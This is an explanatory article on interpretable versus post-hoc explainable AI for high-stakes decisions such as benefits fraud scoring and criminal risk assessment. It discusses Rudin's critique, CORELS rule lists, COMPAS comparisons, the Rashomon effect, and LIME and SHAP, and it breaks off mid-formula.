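# Interpretable, explainable and controllable AI: why after-the-fact explanations may not be enough for high-stakes decisions

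## The three notions and the argument

An artificial intelligence (AI) system can be more or less interpretable, explainable and controllable. An interpretable system is one whose reasoning a person can read. An explainable system is one whose results someone can account for in terms people understand, and a controllable system is one whose behaviour people can change, overrule or stop. These properties matter most when a court, welfare office or hospital uses the system for a *high-stakes decision*, one that can seriously affect a person's liberty, income, health or legal position. Many systems used for such decisions have internal workings that are hard or impossible to follow. A large research field, explainable AI, develops methods that produce an explanation after the system has given its result. Researchers disagree about whether such explanations are good enough for high-stakes decisions.

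### What a predictive model does

Most of the systems in question contain a predictive model, a procedure that takes facts about a case (the inputs) and returns a number or a label. "Predictive" is a little misleading because the output need not be about the future. In the joint AI terminology standard of the international standards bodies ISO and IEC (ISO/IEC, 2022), a prediction is the primary output of an AI system, and diagnosing a power failure that has already happened counts as one.

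In machine learning, developers collect past cases with known outcomes instead of writing the procedure by hand. A training program adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs fit those outcomes as closely as possible. The developers then run the model on new people. The past outcomes come from records, and according to the same standard, a recorded outcome, known as "ground truth", need not match the real-world value. If caseworkers recorded honest mistakes as fraud, a model trained on their files will make the same error.

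The system's output is often a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the organisation acts. That choice is a matter of policy, and it depends on how many investigators the office has and how many innocent people it is willing to investigate.

The example here is an invented benefits office that scores every applicant on two risk signs and investigates everyone with 40 points or more. The points only rank applicants, so a score of 70 does not mean a 70 per cent chance that something is wrong.

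| Late paperwork | Recent change of address | Score | What the office does |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 10 | Nothing |
| Yes | No | 20 | Nothing |
| No | Yes | 30 | Nothing |
| Yes | Yes | 70 | Investigates |

Ms A handed in her papers late and, according to the office's records, moved recently. She scores 70, so the office opens an investigation that may delay the money she lives on. Late paperwork alone adds 10 points to the lowest score of 10, and a change of address alone adds 20. If these effects were just added together, Ms A would score 40. The other 30 points come from the combination, and neither sign alone would have led to an investigation.

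The model is only a small part of the system that handles her case. The system also includes the application form, the database with her address history, the software that fetches the two inputs, the threshold, and the screen on which a caseworker reads "70". The decision itself is the office's act of opening an investigation, whether a caseworker or the software starts it. Mistakes can occur at each point. The model may give house moves too much weight, the database may list a move that never took place, or an investigator may misread an accurate file.

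The standards do not use "decision" consistently. In the 2022 terminology, decisions and actions can follow a prediction, so they are distinct from it. In the later ISO/IEC specification on explainability (2025), "decision" means whatever the AI system itself produces, so the bare number 70 would be one. For Ms A, the decision that counts is the office's. The UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, takes a similar view in *What goes into an explanation?*. Where staff have a meaningful part in a decision, it says, the organisation must also tell the person affected how and why the staff reached their judgement with the help of the AI output.

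### Two kinds of black box

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) describes a black box as a model that is too complicated for any human to comprehend, proprietary, or both. Outsiders know which variables a complicated but public model uses and can study its parts, but they may not even be able to run test cases through a simple model that is secret. Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, believes that COMPAS, a risk score widely used in the US justice system, is simple but secret. She also points out that vendors who want to keep a model secret have a perverse incentive to make it complicated, because outsiders can easily reverse-engineer a model with few variables.

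The explainability specification distinguishes a *closed box*, which lets other software obtain only its outputs, from an *opaque box*, which lacks what ISO/IEC call intrinsic interpretability, meaning that its criteria can't be read in its structure or content. The two need different remedies. If a vendor kept the benefits table secret, publishing it would solve the problem, but publishing a neural network's millions of parameters would not help most readers understand its criteria.

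The table is too small to stay opaque for long, since anyone who could run four test cases would know all of its behaviour. But real models usually take far more inputs. Thirty yes-or-no inputs allow more than a billion combinations, too many for anyone to try.

### What the words mean, and to whom

Interpretability, in the sense most relevant here, is a property of the model itself. An *interpretable model* is one whose makers have restricted its form ("constrained in model form", as Rudin puts it) so that a person can follow how it turns inputs into a result. Rudin adds that no all-purpose definition is possible, because what helps people follow a model differs from field to field. In one field it may be a short list of rules, and in another a guarantee that the score only ever rises as a certain input rises. Interpretability also varies in degree, from models in which people can see how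 all the variables work together to models with only a light constraint or two. The explainability specification includes a demanding test called *simulatability*, which is whether people can take the information, apply the criteria in their heads and arrive at the output. The benefits table passes this test, since anyone who knows the two facts about Ms A can get to 70.

Explainability is broader than interpretability. A system is explainable if someone can account for its results, by any means, in terms people understand. One way is to read an interpretable model. Another is to use a *post-hoc explanation*, which a separate method produces after the fact. Rudin describes the most common type as a second model that is supposed to replicate most of the black box's behaviour.

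*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines an explanation as evidence, support or reasoning related to a system's output or process. Under its first principle, a system only has to supply an explanation, which need not be correct, informative or intelligible. Under further principles, the intended audience must be able to understand the explanation, and it must correctly reflect how the system works. The report also distinguishes the accuracy of an explanation from the accuracy of the decision. The office might be right to investigate Ms A but wrong about why the model picked her out, or it might accurately explain why the model picked out the wrong person.

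ISO/IEC's 2025 definitions distinguish a *rationale*, the information on which the system bases its result, from a *justification*, information that would be sufficient for choosing that result whether or not the system used it. Either becomes an "explanation" when someone expresses it in a way humans can understand. Under this definition, the office could explain the result to Ms A by giving her an excellent reason for investigating her that had nothing to do with her score. A result is justifiable if anyone can give good reasons for it, whether or not those reasons are the actual grounds.

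A system is controllable to the extent that people can change, overrule or stop its behaviour and can predict the effect of their intervention. ISO/IEC (2024) defines controllability as the property that lets a controller intervene in the system's functioning, and adds that it can be important for systems whose techniques cannot provide full explainability. Control usually lies with whoever runs the system, whereas *contestability* is the affected person's ability to challenge a decision and have it reconsidered. An office can have complete control of its software and still give Ms A no way to challenge a decision.

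Usage varies, and some authors treat interpretability and explainability as synonyms. ITI (2022), a technology trade association, notes this and adopts "explainability" to establish a common vocabulary. Williams, Cloete and colleagues (2022), in *From transparency to accountability of intelligent systems*, compared a wide range of policy documents and found that explainability overlaps most with the other concepts. In a House of Lords committee's report, explainability largely coincides with interpretability in the technical sense, while other writers, including Rudin, reserve "explainability" for post-hoc accounts of black boxes. As Williams and colleagues use the word, *explaining* a system also requires the operator to select information and give an account to a particular audience. *What explainable AI is, why it matters*, a guest essay on the OECD's AI policy site, treats interpretability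 as one of several concepts within explainability.

Rudin and NIST differ most sharply in how they define these terms. In NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a risk-management framework that the institute is now revising, explainability concerns the mechanisms underlying a system's operation and answers *how* it reached a decision. Interpretability concerns the meaning of the output for the user and answers *why*. NIST's explainability is therefore quite close to Rudin's interpretability, and a reader who applies one source's definitions to the other will get the meanings nearly backwards. ITI, unlike NIST, assigns the "why" to explainability. The 2025 ISO/IEC specification acknowledges "a certain terminological inconsistency" in the field, adopts explainability as an umbrella term and does not separate it from interpretability.

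ISO/IEC has a separate specification for controllability. NIST does not list controllability among the characteristics of trustworthy AI and instead covers the ability to shut down or modify a system under safety. None of these choices is wrong, but an umbrella term hides the difference between reading a model and reading a separate account of it. The dispute over after-the-fact explanations is about that difference.

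### How the properties come apart

A rule can be easy to read and still be outside the control of the people who apply it. Suppose a regulation contains the four-line table. Ms A can read it and see that the two signs together put her over 40. She can also see a mistake, because she has lived in the same flat for nine years and a clerk accidentally entered a new address. But the regulation doesn't allow any official to amend the entry, depart from the score or suspend the table.

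In another version of the case, a large neural network replaces the table. It takes in Ms A's whole file and also gives her 70, but nobody, including the vendor, can explain why. The contract allows the office manager to change the threshold and to switch the scoring off. If the manager raises the threshold to 80, Ms A drops off the list, along with everyone else who scored between 40 and 79. If the manager switches the scoring off, the office goes back to checking files at random. The manager knows fairly well what each of these steps will do, but has no idea what Ms A's 70 is based on.

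In the final case, the vendor adds explanation software to the same network, and the manager's powers are withdrawn. Ms A receives a letter that names a recent change of address as the main reason for her score. The letter may correctly describe how the network produced the score. She brings her lease to the office and proves that she never moved, and the caseworker believes her. But the software does not allow corrections and the office's rules require staff to act on the score, so she remains under investigation despite having an explanation.

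### The argument

The argument against relying on after-the-fact explanations combines two objections. The first, which is central to Rudin's paper, is that the explanations may be inaccurate. The second is that they don't do everything that is needed.

(1) An authority that makes a high-stakes decision about a person owes that person the actual reasons for the decision and a way to get errors corrected.

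(2) Post-hoc explanations do not reliably give the actual grounds.

(3) Even a true account of the grounds corrects nothing by itself.

Therefore, post-hoc explanations are not enough.

An obvious reply is that nothing better exists, so that explanations of this kind, whatever their faults, are the best that anyone can offer. The answer to that reply needs a further premise:

(4) Readable and correctable systems are available at an acceptable cost.

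Premise (1) sets two requirements, grounds and correction. According to (2), post-hoc explanations cannot be relied on for the grounds, and according to (3), they do not supply the correction. Either shortfall is enough for the conclusion to follow. A method whose explanations were always true would refute (2) but not (3). To resist the conclusion, a defender of post-hoc explanations must reject at least part of (1) or refute both (2) and (3).

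The premises are different kinds of claim. The first is moral and legal, and much depends on the word "actual", which requires an authority to give the rationale, in ISO/IEC's sense. Anyone who thinks an authority owes only a sound justification will reject this premise, however bad the explanation methods turn out to be.

The second is an empirical claim about those methods, and it can hold even if some of their explanations are true. In the example of the letter about the change of address, suppose the office uses the four-line table after all. A change of address alone scores 30, which does not lead to an investigation. The actual reason for the investigation is the change of address combined with late paperwork, so a letter that mentions only the address leaves out half the reason.

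The key words in (3) are "by itself". According to the OECD essay, post-hoc methods clarify outputs "without interfering with the models themselves". An explanation can still be the first step towards a correction if it shows Ms A what to dispute and somebody has the authority and technical means to act on what she says. Williams and colleagues list this capacity to act separately as *remediability*, the ability to take corrective action or provide a remedy for a party who has suffered harm.

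The fourth premise covers readability, correctability and what must be given up to get them, which may include accuracy as well as money. Rudin reports that she has not yet found a high-stakes application that requires a complete black box, whereas the OECD essay presents a trade-off between performance and interpretability as a fact about modern AI. The conclusion does not depend on (4), because post-hoc explanations could fall short of what an authority owes even if there were no alternative. The authority would then have to choose between an inadequate system and none.

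## Interpretable models and their accuracy

Anyone can follow the benefits office's table because it has two inputs and four lines. A court or welfare office usually has dozens of facts on file about each person, and premise (4) holds only if a model built from such a file can stay readable without predicting much worse. That depends on which readable forms exist and how well they predict in direct comparisons with models that nobody can follow.

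### Rules, points and curves

A *rule list* is a series of if-then statements that the reader checks in order, stopping at the first one that fits the case. A *decision tree* sorts each case through a series of questions until it reaches a prediction. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (Rudin and Carlson, 2019) includes a small tree that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest for anyone with more than three prior crimes. Among the others, it predicts no arrest for people aged 26 or over, and for younger people the prediction depends on the number of prior crimes and on any juvenile record.

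A *scoring system* adds and subtracts a few whole numbers. Criminologists have written such systems by hand since the 1920s, and doctors use hundreds of them. Rudin gives an example, produced from data by a program called RiskSLIM, that estimates the risk of arrest within three years of release. It adds points for prior arrests and for release between the ages of 18 and 24, and subtracts one for release at 40 or later. Unlike the benefits office's points, these convert into a probability. A total of 0 means a risk of 26.9 per cent, 1 means 50 per cent and 2 means 73.1 per cent. Mr B, an invented defendant, leaves jail at 22 with two prior arrests, neither under a local ordinance. He gets one point for the arrests and one for his age, so his estimated risk is 73.1 per cent.

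An *additive model* has one curve for each input. To get a result for a person, the reader finds the height of each curve at that person's value and adds the heights. If all the curves are straight lines, the model is an ordinary linear model. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) considers linear models too simple for most purposes. For example, a straight line forces the predicted risk of rearrest to change by the same amount with every year of age, but the actual risk falls and then levels off. The best-known modern additive model is the Explainable Boosting Machine from Microsoft Research. It divides each input into small ranges and gives each range a fixed contribution, so its curves look like staircases.

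A purely additive model cannot represent effects that depend on a combination of inputs, like the one behind Ms A's score of 70. The closest additive version of the benefits table (by squared error) replaces the scores 10, 20, 30 and 70 with 2.5, 27.5, 37.5 and 62.5. Every score is off by 7.5 points, but with a threshold of 40 the office would still investigate the same people. If the combination matters more than it does here, developers can add a separate chart for the pair of inputs, though this gives people one more chart to read.

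### A penalty for size

The programs that learn these models have a common objective. They look for the model with the lowest value of

error on past cases + λ × size of the model,

where the error is the share of past cases that the model gets wrong (RiskSLIM uses a smoother measure) and the size is the number of rules, branches or point values. The number λ (lambda) is the price of size. With λ at 0.01, a list gains a rule only if that rule reduces the error by at least one percentage point. The designer may therefore knowingly give up a little accuracy on past cases for a shorter model.

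Shortness also helps on new cases. A model with enough freedom can fit accidents of the training data that will not recur, which is known as overfitting. Rudin and Carlson present a standard guarantee against it. If a program chooses from a fixed set of |F| possible models after seeing n independent past cases, then with probability at least 1 − δ the chosen model's error on new cases from the same source exceeds its error on past cases by at most

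√((ln |F| + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

Suppose there are 6,217 past cases and the program may pick any list of three rules built from 122 conditions. There are about 28 million possible lists, counting the different predictions each rule can make, and the formula gives a margin of about 4 percentage points at 95 per cent confidence. For a class of 2 to the power of 1,000 models, the margin is about 24 points. This is a worst-case guarantee, and complicated models often do far better, but it explains why a simple model need not be less accurate on new cases.

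Finding the best short model is hard. Older decision-tree programs such as CART, from 1984, add whichever condition looks best at each step and prune the tree afterwards. Rudin complains that they may use 200 conditions where five would work as well. When such a tree predicts badly, it is unclear whether trees are unsuited to the problem or the program failed to find a good tree.

### How CORELS searches

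Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, present CORELS, an algorithm that finds the best rule list under this objective and proves that no better one exists. For data on rearrest, they turned each person's file into 13 yes-or-no facts and used these singly or in pairs to form about 122 candidate conditions, such as "aged 18 to 20 and male". Because order matters in a rule list, 122 conditions can form about 1.8 million sequences of three and 25 billion sequences of five, so trying every sequence soon becomes impractical as lists get longer.

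CORELS builds its lists from the top, giving each rule the prediction that is right for most of the people the rule catches. Later rules can't change the prediction for someone already caught, so every list with the same opening keeps that opening's mistakes and the penalty for its rules. No list with this opening can score lower than the sum of the two. If that sum is no lower than the score of the best complete list so far, the program discards the opening and every list that could grow from it. Computer scientists call this method *branch and bound*.

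Suppose λ is 0.01, there are 1,000 past cases, and the best list so far has three rules and makes 300 mistakes. Its value is 0.30 + 0.03 = 0.33. A two-rule opening that already makes 320 mistakes has a floor of 0.32 + 0.02 = 0.34, so CORELS discards every list that begins with it. Another two-rule opening makes 305 mistakes, and its floor of 0.325 is still low enough. But any third rule would raise the floor to at least 0.335, so CORELS can rule out all the longer lists and check only the two-rule list itself.

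CORELS also takes other shortcuts. A rule that catches less than a share λ of the cases cannot belong to an optimal list, because deleting it would lower the penalty by more than it could raise the error rate. When two openings contain the same rules in a different order, CORELS keeps only the better one. And if people with identical files had different outcomes, every model is wrong about some of them, which raises the floor again. The search ends when no openings are left to check. On the datasets Angelino and colleagues used, CORELS usually found the optimal list within seconds and proved it optimal within about ten minutes.

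The list is proven optimal only for the training data, the candidate conditions and the chosen λ. A different kind of model might still predict better, and the list may be less accurate for people outside the training data. Angelino and colleagues warn that their lists are unsuitable for making policy as they stand, because they are not causal and do not account for how serious each kind of mistake is.

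### The rule list for rearrest

This is the CORELS list that Rudin sets against COMPAS, the secret risk score:

1. If the person is 18 to 20 and male, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

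Suppose Mr B's two arrests both count as prior offences. At 22 he is too old for rule 1, but rule 2 fits, so the list predicts an arrest. His lawyer needs to check only his age and his record. If one of the two offences belongs to another man with the same name, no rule fits and the prediction changes to "no arrest". It would also change on Mr B's 24th birthday, even if his record stayed the same.

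The model predicts "no arrest" for a 19-year-old woman with three prior offences but "arrest" for a 22-year-old woman with the same record, although risk generally falls with age. The penalty for size, λ, is a likely cause. Angelino and colleagues set λ to 0.005 for their comparison with COMPAS, so an extra rule has to prevent roughly 31 mistakes among the 6,217 people in the training data, and there may be too few young women with such records to justify one. The defence can point to this anomaly in court because it can read the whole model.

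### Short models against COMPAS

Angelino and colleagues tested how well CORELS predicted new criminal charges within two years, using the records of 6,907 people whom Broward County, Florida, had scored with COMPAS before trial in 2013 and 2014. They divided the records into ten parts and tested on each part in turn after training on the other nine. They counted a COMPAS score of 5 or more, on its scale of 1 to 10, as a prediction of a new charge.

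On average, the rule lists were right in 66.5 per cent of the test cases and COMPAS in 66.0 per cent. The difference of half a point amounts to three or four people in a test part of 692. It is no evidence that either is better, because results varied between the ten parts with a standard deviation of nearly two percentage points. The 66.5 per cent is an average over ten slightly different lists, none of them exactly the one printed above.

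Neither result is impressive, because about 46 per cent of these people faced a new charge, so predicting "no" every time would have been right about 54 per cent of the time. CORELS also had an advantage because it was trained on records from the same county, while experts designed COMPAS using surveys and their own knowledge. Reducing COMPAS's ten-point scale to yes or no also discards some of its information.

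A larger problem is that the comparison may not show that a short model can match a complicated machine-learning model. If Rudin is right that COMPAS is simple but secret, the result shows only that a short public model can match a secret one with more than 130 inputs.

*AI-Assisted Sentencing Modeling Under Explainability Constraints* (2026) gives the main figures from a study by Dressel and Farid (2018), which has the same limitation. Dressel and Farid recruited people online and showed them seven facts about each defendant, including age, sex, the charge and the number of prior crimes. The participants predicted correctly 62.1 per cent of the time, and COMPAS 65.4 per cent. A logistic regression, a standard linear model, did as well as COMPAS with just two inputs, age and total number of prior convictions. Lin and colleagues later found that algorithms have a clearer advantage over people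 when people get no prompt feedback and the information is less tidy, as in real courts. That supports using a formula, though not necessarily a complicated one.

The 2026 study is more relevant to complicated models. It used the Broward data to compare an Explainable Boosting Machine that allowed up to ten pairs of inputs with three black boxes, which were boosted trees (hundreds of small trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before), a random forest and a small neural network. The study measured AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen person who reoffended has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. Random guessing gives 0.5. The Explainable Boosting Machine reached 0.71, and the black boxes reached between 0.70 and 0.72.

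The gap was about 0.01 in either direction. However, the 1,543 people in the test group entered the data between July and December 2014, and the records of their outcomes stop in April 2016, so none of them had the full two years of follow-up that the outcome requires. This flaw affects all the models, so it probably matters less for the gap than for the absolute figures. The data also come from only one county, the same one that nearly everyone else has used.

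The organisers of a 2018 credit-risk competition told entrants to build a black box and explain it afterwards. Rudin and her colleagues submitted an additive model instead and won a prize, and she reports no difference in performance between the interpretable models and the explained black boxes. Much of the evidence that interpretable models are as accurate as black boxes comes from Rudin and her collaborators, who develop and promote interpretable models. She also points out a bias in favour of complicated models. Machine-learning journals and conferences often reject papers that report small gains or none, so researchers have a reason to tune their own complicated method more carefully than the simple baseline.

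### The New York electrical grid

The comparisons so far treat the data as fixed. Rudin thinks this misses the main benefit of a readable model. Her example is a project she joined in 2007 to predict manhole fires and explosions in New York City. The records included free-text trouble tickets typed by dispatchers, the results of a new inspection programme, and accounts of electrical cables going back to the nineteenth century. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent, and boosting and other complex methods did no better than logistic regression.

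Much larger gains came from reading the models. The power company's engineers could see what a logistic regression relied on, and their comments helped the team correct faults in the dataset and drop false assumptions about how the records were created. The team then rebuilt the inputs and retrained the models. According to Rudin, this improved performance significantly, and the team's most accurate models were short and used inputs that were meaningful to engineers.

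This example weakens the usual picture of a trade-off, in which a designer gives up accuracy for every gain in readability. A benefits office that could see how much weight its model puts on address changes would have a reason to check whether its address records are reliable. A sceptic could still prefer a black box, because the team could have used readable models to clean the data and then trained a complicated model on the clean version, which might have been slightly more accurate. Rudin also doesn't quantify the improvement.

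### Why a simple model often exists

In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman argued that accuracy and simplicity conflict. He gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. He also observed that many very different models often fit the same data about equally well, and called this the *Rashomon effect*, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. Rudin argues in her 2025 essay that this effect largely undermines his claim that accuracy and simplicity conflict. In her view, he saw a conflict because the simple models he had in mind were linear models and trees from CART, which does not search for the best tree.

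The *Rashomon set* is the set of all models whose error is within a small margin ε of the best model's. If the best model is wrong 33 per cent of the time and ε is one percentage point, the set includes every model with an error of up to 34 per cent. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) proves that, under certain assumptions, a large Rashomon set includes simpler models.

Models can be treated as points in a space, with models that give similar outputs close together. If the Rashomon set (the set of models that predict well) is large, it may contain a complicated model along with its whole neighbourhood. If simple functions can also closely approximate complicated ones, a simple model will lie in that neighbourhood and so will also predict well.

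Noise in the outcomes makes a large set of about equally good models more likely. Suppose 100 people have identical files and 60 of them are later rearrested. Any model, however complicated, has to give all 100 the same prediction, so it will be wrong about at least 40. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) and *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) explain how this noise leads to simpler models. Random outcomes make a model's measured error vary more from one sample to the next. Complicated models then do worse on new cases, so analysts choose from a simpler class, where a larger share of the models is about equally good.

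This reasoning applies well to predicting rearrest, and probably benefit fraud, because people with identical records go on to act differently. It applies less well when the inputs determine the answer, such as whether a photograph contains a chair, because a model that captures more detail can keep improving. Even then, simple models sometimes do well. Nearly every method can read the handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard test set with little noise.

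The distinction also matters for after-the-fact explanations. A black box always gives the same output for the same input, so a second model that imitates it has a noiseless target. *Amazing Things* concludes that imitating a chosen model will generally involve a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity, while learning from real, noisy outcomes will not.

An analyst can't observe the whole Rashomon set but can look for signs that it is large. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) recommends running many different algorithms. If they all perform about the same, the set is probably large and a simple model is worth searching for. This is a rule of thumb based on a correlation. The theorems also use "simpler" in a mathematical sense, such as a polynomial of lower degree, which may be no easier for a judge to read. Even if a good simple model exists, people may not be able to find it, which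 is why search algorithms like CORELS matter.

Equally accurate models can make different predictions about the same person. The printed rule list predicts an arrest for a 23-year-old man with two prior offences. In the tests against COMPAS, the most common list ended the equivalent rule at 22, and would have predicted no arrest for him. Rudin sees the choice among such models as an advantage, because experts can pick the one that makes most sense to them. But the 23-year-old could fairly ask why the court picked the one that counts against him, and the court could not justify its choice by saying that the model was the most accurate.

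### Where complicated models keep their lead

Neural networks dominate work with images, sound and language, and Rudin does not dispute this. The raw inputs there are pixels or words, and nobody could make sense of a short list of rules about individual pixels. For images, she proposes a network that compares parts of a new picture with typical parts of training pictures. It might classify a bird as a clay-colored sparrow because the bird's head and throat resemble those of known sparrows. The network actually uses these comparisons to compute its answer, and Rudin reports that such networks are about as accurate as the black boxes her colleagues built them from. However, these networks are harder to train, and although the reader can see which parts were matched, the measure of similarity behind the match is still learned by a neural network.

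This matters to courts because police already use black-box systems, including facial recognition, according to *The Right to a Glass Box* (Garrett and Rudin, 2024). Authorities also hold much text, such as probation reports and caseworkers' notes. The outcomes predicted from this text may be as noisy as any others, in which case a more complex model would gain little accuracy, but someone still has to turn the text into inputs that people can read. The New York team did this with its trouble tickets, and it took years of work with engineers.

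For tabular data, the recent literature is more favourable to interpretable models, but the evidence is weaker than it seems. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes the Explainable Boosting Machine as about as accurate as XGBoost, a leading program for boosted trees. The paper bases this comparison on earlier publications and adds no independent measurement.

*Revisiting Chebyshev Polynomial and Anisotropic RBF Models for Tabular Regression* (2026) describes a much broader test of predicting numbers, with 55 datasets of between 442 and 581,835 cases. To save computing time, the researchers switched off the additive model's ability to represent pairs of inputs, which they acknowledge may understate what it can do. Any gap measured this way comes partly from leaving out combinations like the one that decided Ms A's case. A fair benchmark would report the additive model's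 results both with and without pairs.

Pretrained tabular models, which are neural networks trained on a great many tables before being applied to a new one, are a newer challenge. The Broward study did not include one, so its gap of about 0.01 is not evidence about them. None of these comparisons use data from a benefits office either. Premise (4) therefore has good support where the inputs are meaningful facts in a table and the outcome is noisy, as with rearrest. It has much weaker support for images and text, and the size of the gap between interpretable models and the newest black boxes is still unknown.

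### How large a gap would matter

Rudin suggests banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. She also offers a weaker rule, which would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are at the same task. The stronger rule doesn't settle what an authority should do if its black box is one percentage point more accurate, and the authority would first need to know whether that difference is real. If a model is correct for 67 per cent of 1,543 people, the margin of error is more than two points either way, so a test of that size could miss a real one-point difference or show one that doesn't exist.

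Overall accuracy is often the wrong measure. Suppose 300 of the benefits office's 10,000 applicants have incorrect claims, and the office can investigate 500 applicants. If a black box selects the 500, the office finds 150 of the incorrect claims. If a readable model selects them, it finds 140. The models' accuracies are 95.0 and 94.8 per cent. Investigating nobody would be 97 per cent accurate, but the office would find none of the incorrect claims.

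Because of this gap in accuracy, the office misses ten more incorrect claims and investigates ten more honest applicants with the readable model. These extra errors are well worth accepting if reading the model leads staff to a faulty address feed that would have put 50 people like Ms A under investigation. If reading it never leads to any correction, the only benefit is that the office can give reasons, which it owes anyway under premise (1).

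A wrong prediction in court can keep a person in jail needlessly or release someone who then commits a crime, and a percentage point of accuracy can consist of either error. Courts also face choices that change accuracy by more than the gaps above. In *AI-Assisted Sentencing Modeling Under Explainability Constraints*, researchers reset the additive model's thresholds so that Black and white defendants who did not reoffend were equally likely to get a high-risk label. Accuracy fell from 66.9 to 64.2 per cent, and the model missed more of the Black defendants who did reoffend. A court might reasonably accept or refuse that trade-off. But a court willing to consider losing 2.7 points for fairness should also be willing to consider losing half a point for readable grounds.

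Garrett and Rudin argue that the government should have to justify any black box in a criminal case with strong evidence. They also claim that black boxes predictably perform worse in criminal justice, because lawyers and judges cannot detect errors in the underlying data. The Broward figures show a tie, so they don't support this claim. But the claim is about performance in daily use, where someone may or may not catch the errors, and a test on stored records can't measure that.

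Interpretable models also take more computing and expert time to build, and Rudin concedes that many organisations have no analysts who can do this. She argues that when the stakes are high, a flawed model costs more than the extra time. Vendors have less reason to agree, because it is hard to charge for each use of a model simple enough to fit on an index card.

### What a readable model can still hide

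A model made of readable rules becomes hard to understand if it grows too long. In a list of 200 rules, each rule may be clear, but rule 150 applies only to people whom the first 149 did not catch. The full reason for such a person's result is that rule 150's condition holds and the conditions of the previous 149 rules do not. Rudin describes a format that handles length better, a set of separate grounds in which any one is enough for a decision. A lender might refuse anyone with at least four bad past trades, or anyone with both a very short credit history and one bad trade. Even if there are hundreds of grounds, the lender can tell a refused applicant one that applied to her. But several may apply at once, and then removing only that one would not change the decision.

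A short model can also have inputs that nobody can interpret. Suppose the benefits office adopted the rule "investigate if the paperwork is late and the vendor's risk score is above 8". Ms A could understand the rule completely and still not know why her risk score is 9, because the vendor's model is a black box. The problem is less obvious with a count of prior offences, which sums up decisions by police officers and prosecutors. The rule list doesn't show how they made those decisions.

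A model can also use proxies, which are inputs that carry information about a protected trait such as race. When Angelino and colleagues allowed CORELS to use race, none of the optimal lists used it. Yet both the lists and COMPAS wrongly predicted a new charge more often for Black defendants than for white ones. The researchers point to differences in the inputs, since the Black defendants in the data were on average younger and had 4.4 past crimes, compared with 2.6 for white defendants. A reader of the list sees age and prior offences but not race, and needs the outcomes for each group to discover the difference in errors.

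The problem was easy to see in some old scoring systems. A parole score from 1928 included points for being a "recent immigrant". The benefits table has no line like that, but recent movers may include many people who have just arrived in the country or who cannot afford a stable home. Ms A can read that an address change adds to her score. The office can find out only from its case records whether it mostly adds to the scores of people from a particular group.

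## How after-the-fact explanations are made

Suppose the vendor replaces the benefits office's table with a neural network that gives the same four scores, but nobody can follow how it works. The office can send files to the network and see the scores, and it has to tell Ms A why she got 70. Researchers have developed four main kinds of method for such cases. One fits a simple model around the case, another divides the score among the inputs, a third searches for a change to the inputs that would alter the result, and a fourth, used for pictures, marks the pixels that matter most. Anyone who still has the old table can check these explanations against it.

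### A simple model around one case

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). LIME imitates the black box with a much simpler model, a *local surrogate*, which only has to match the black box on cases close to the one being explained. It is "model-agnostic", meaning it works with any model, because it needs only the black box's outputs.

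The user first describes the case in parts that a person can understand, such as the words of a text or patches of similar pixels in an image. LIME then makes many altered copies of the case by removing parts at random, and gets the black box's output for each copy. It gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. Finally, it fits a simple model to the outputs, usually a sum in which each part adds or subtracts a fixed amount. Those amounts are the explanation. Formally, LIME looks for

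ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, π) + Ω(g) ].

Here x is the case, f is the black box, and g is a candidate from G, the family of simple models that the user allows. "Argmin" means the g that makes the expression in brackets smallest, and ξ(x) is the resulting explanation. Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, which Ribeiro and colleagues use to exclude any g with more than K parts. L measures how badly g imitates f near x:

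L(f, g, π) = Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))².

The sum is over the altered copies. For each copy, z is the black box's input and z′ is the simplified form, a row of ones for parts present and zeros for parts removed. The copy's weight is π(z) = exp(−D² / σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ is the width of the neighbourhood. When σ is small, only copies very similar to the original have much weight.

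Ms A's file has two parts, late paperwork and a change of address, so there are only four possible copies. This example assumes that each comes up equally often. In a very wide neighbourhood, all four count the same, and the best-fitting sum is the additive version of the benefits table described earlier, with 25 points for the paperwork and 35 for the address. If each removed part halves a copy's weight, the amounts become 30 and 40. In a very narrow neighbourhood, they approach 40 and 50, the actual drops in her score when only the paperwork or only the address change is removed. But subtracting both amounts from her score gives −20 for an applicant with neither sign, while the network gives that applicant 10.

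Changing σ therefore changes the explanation, even though the network and Ms A stay the same. Changing K does too, so if the office allows only one part, its letter will mention the change of address but not the paperwork. The choice of parts also matters, since no list of image patches can explain a model that labels sepia photographs "retro". Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well the surrogate fits the altered copies and showing users the result.

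### Dividing up the score

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, which uses them to divide the proceeds or costs of a joint project. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) gives the example of a shared taxi that costs $20. If Alice orders it, her ride costs $10 and Bob adds $10. If Bob orders it, his ride costs $15 and Alice adds $5. Averaging the two cases gives Alice a share of $7.50 and Bob a share of $12.50.

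Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, apply this to models under the name SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). The inputs take the place of the passengers, and they share the difference between a person's score and a *baseline*, the score the explanation starts from. The share of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (|P| − |S| − 1)! / |P|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

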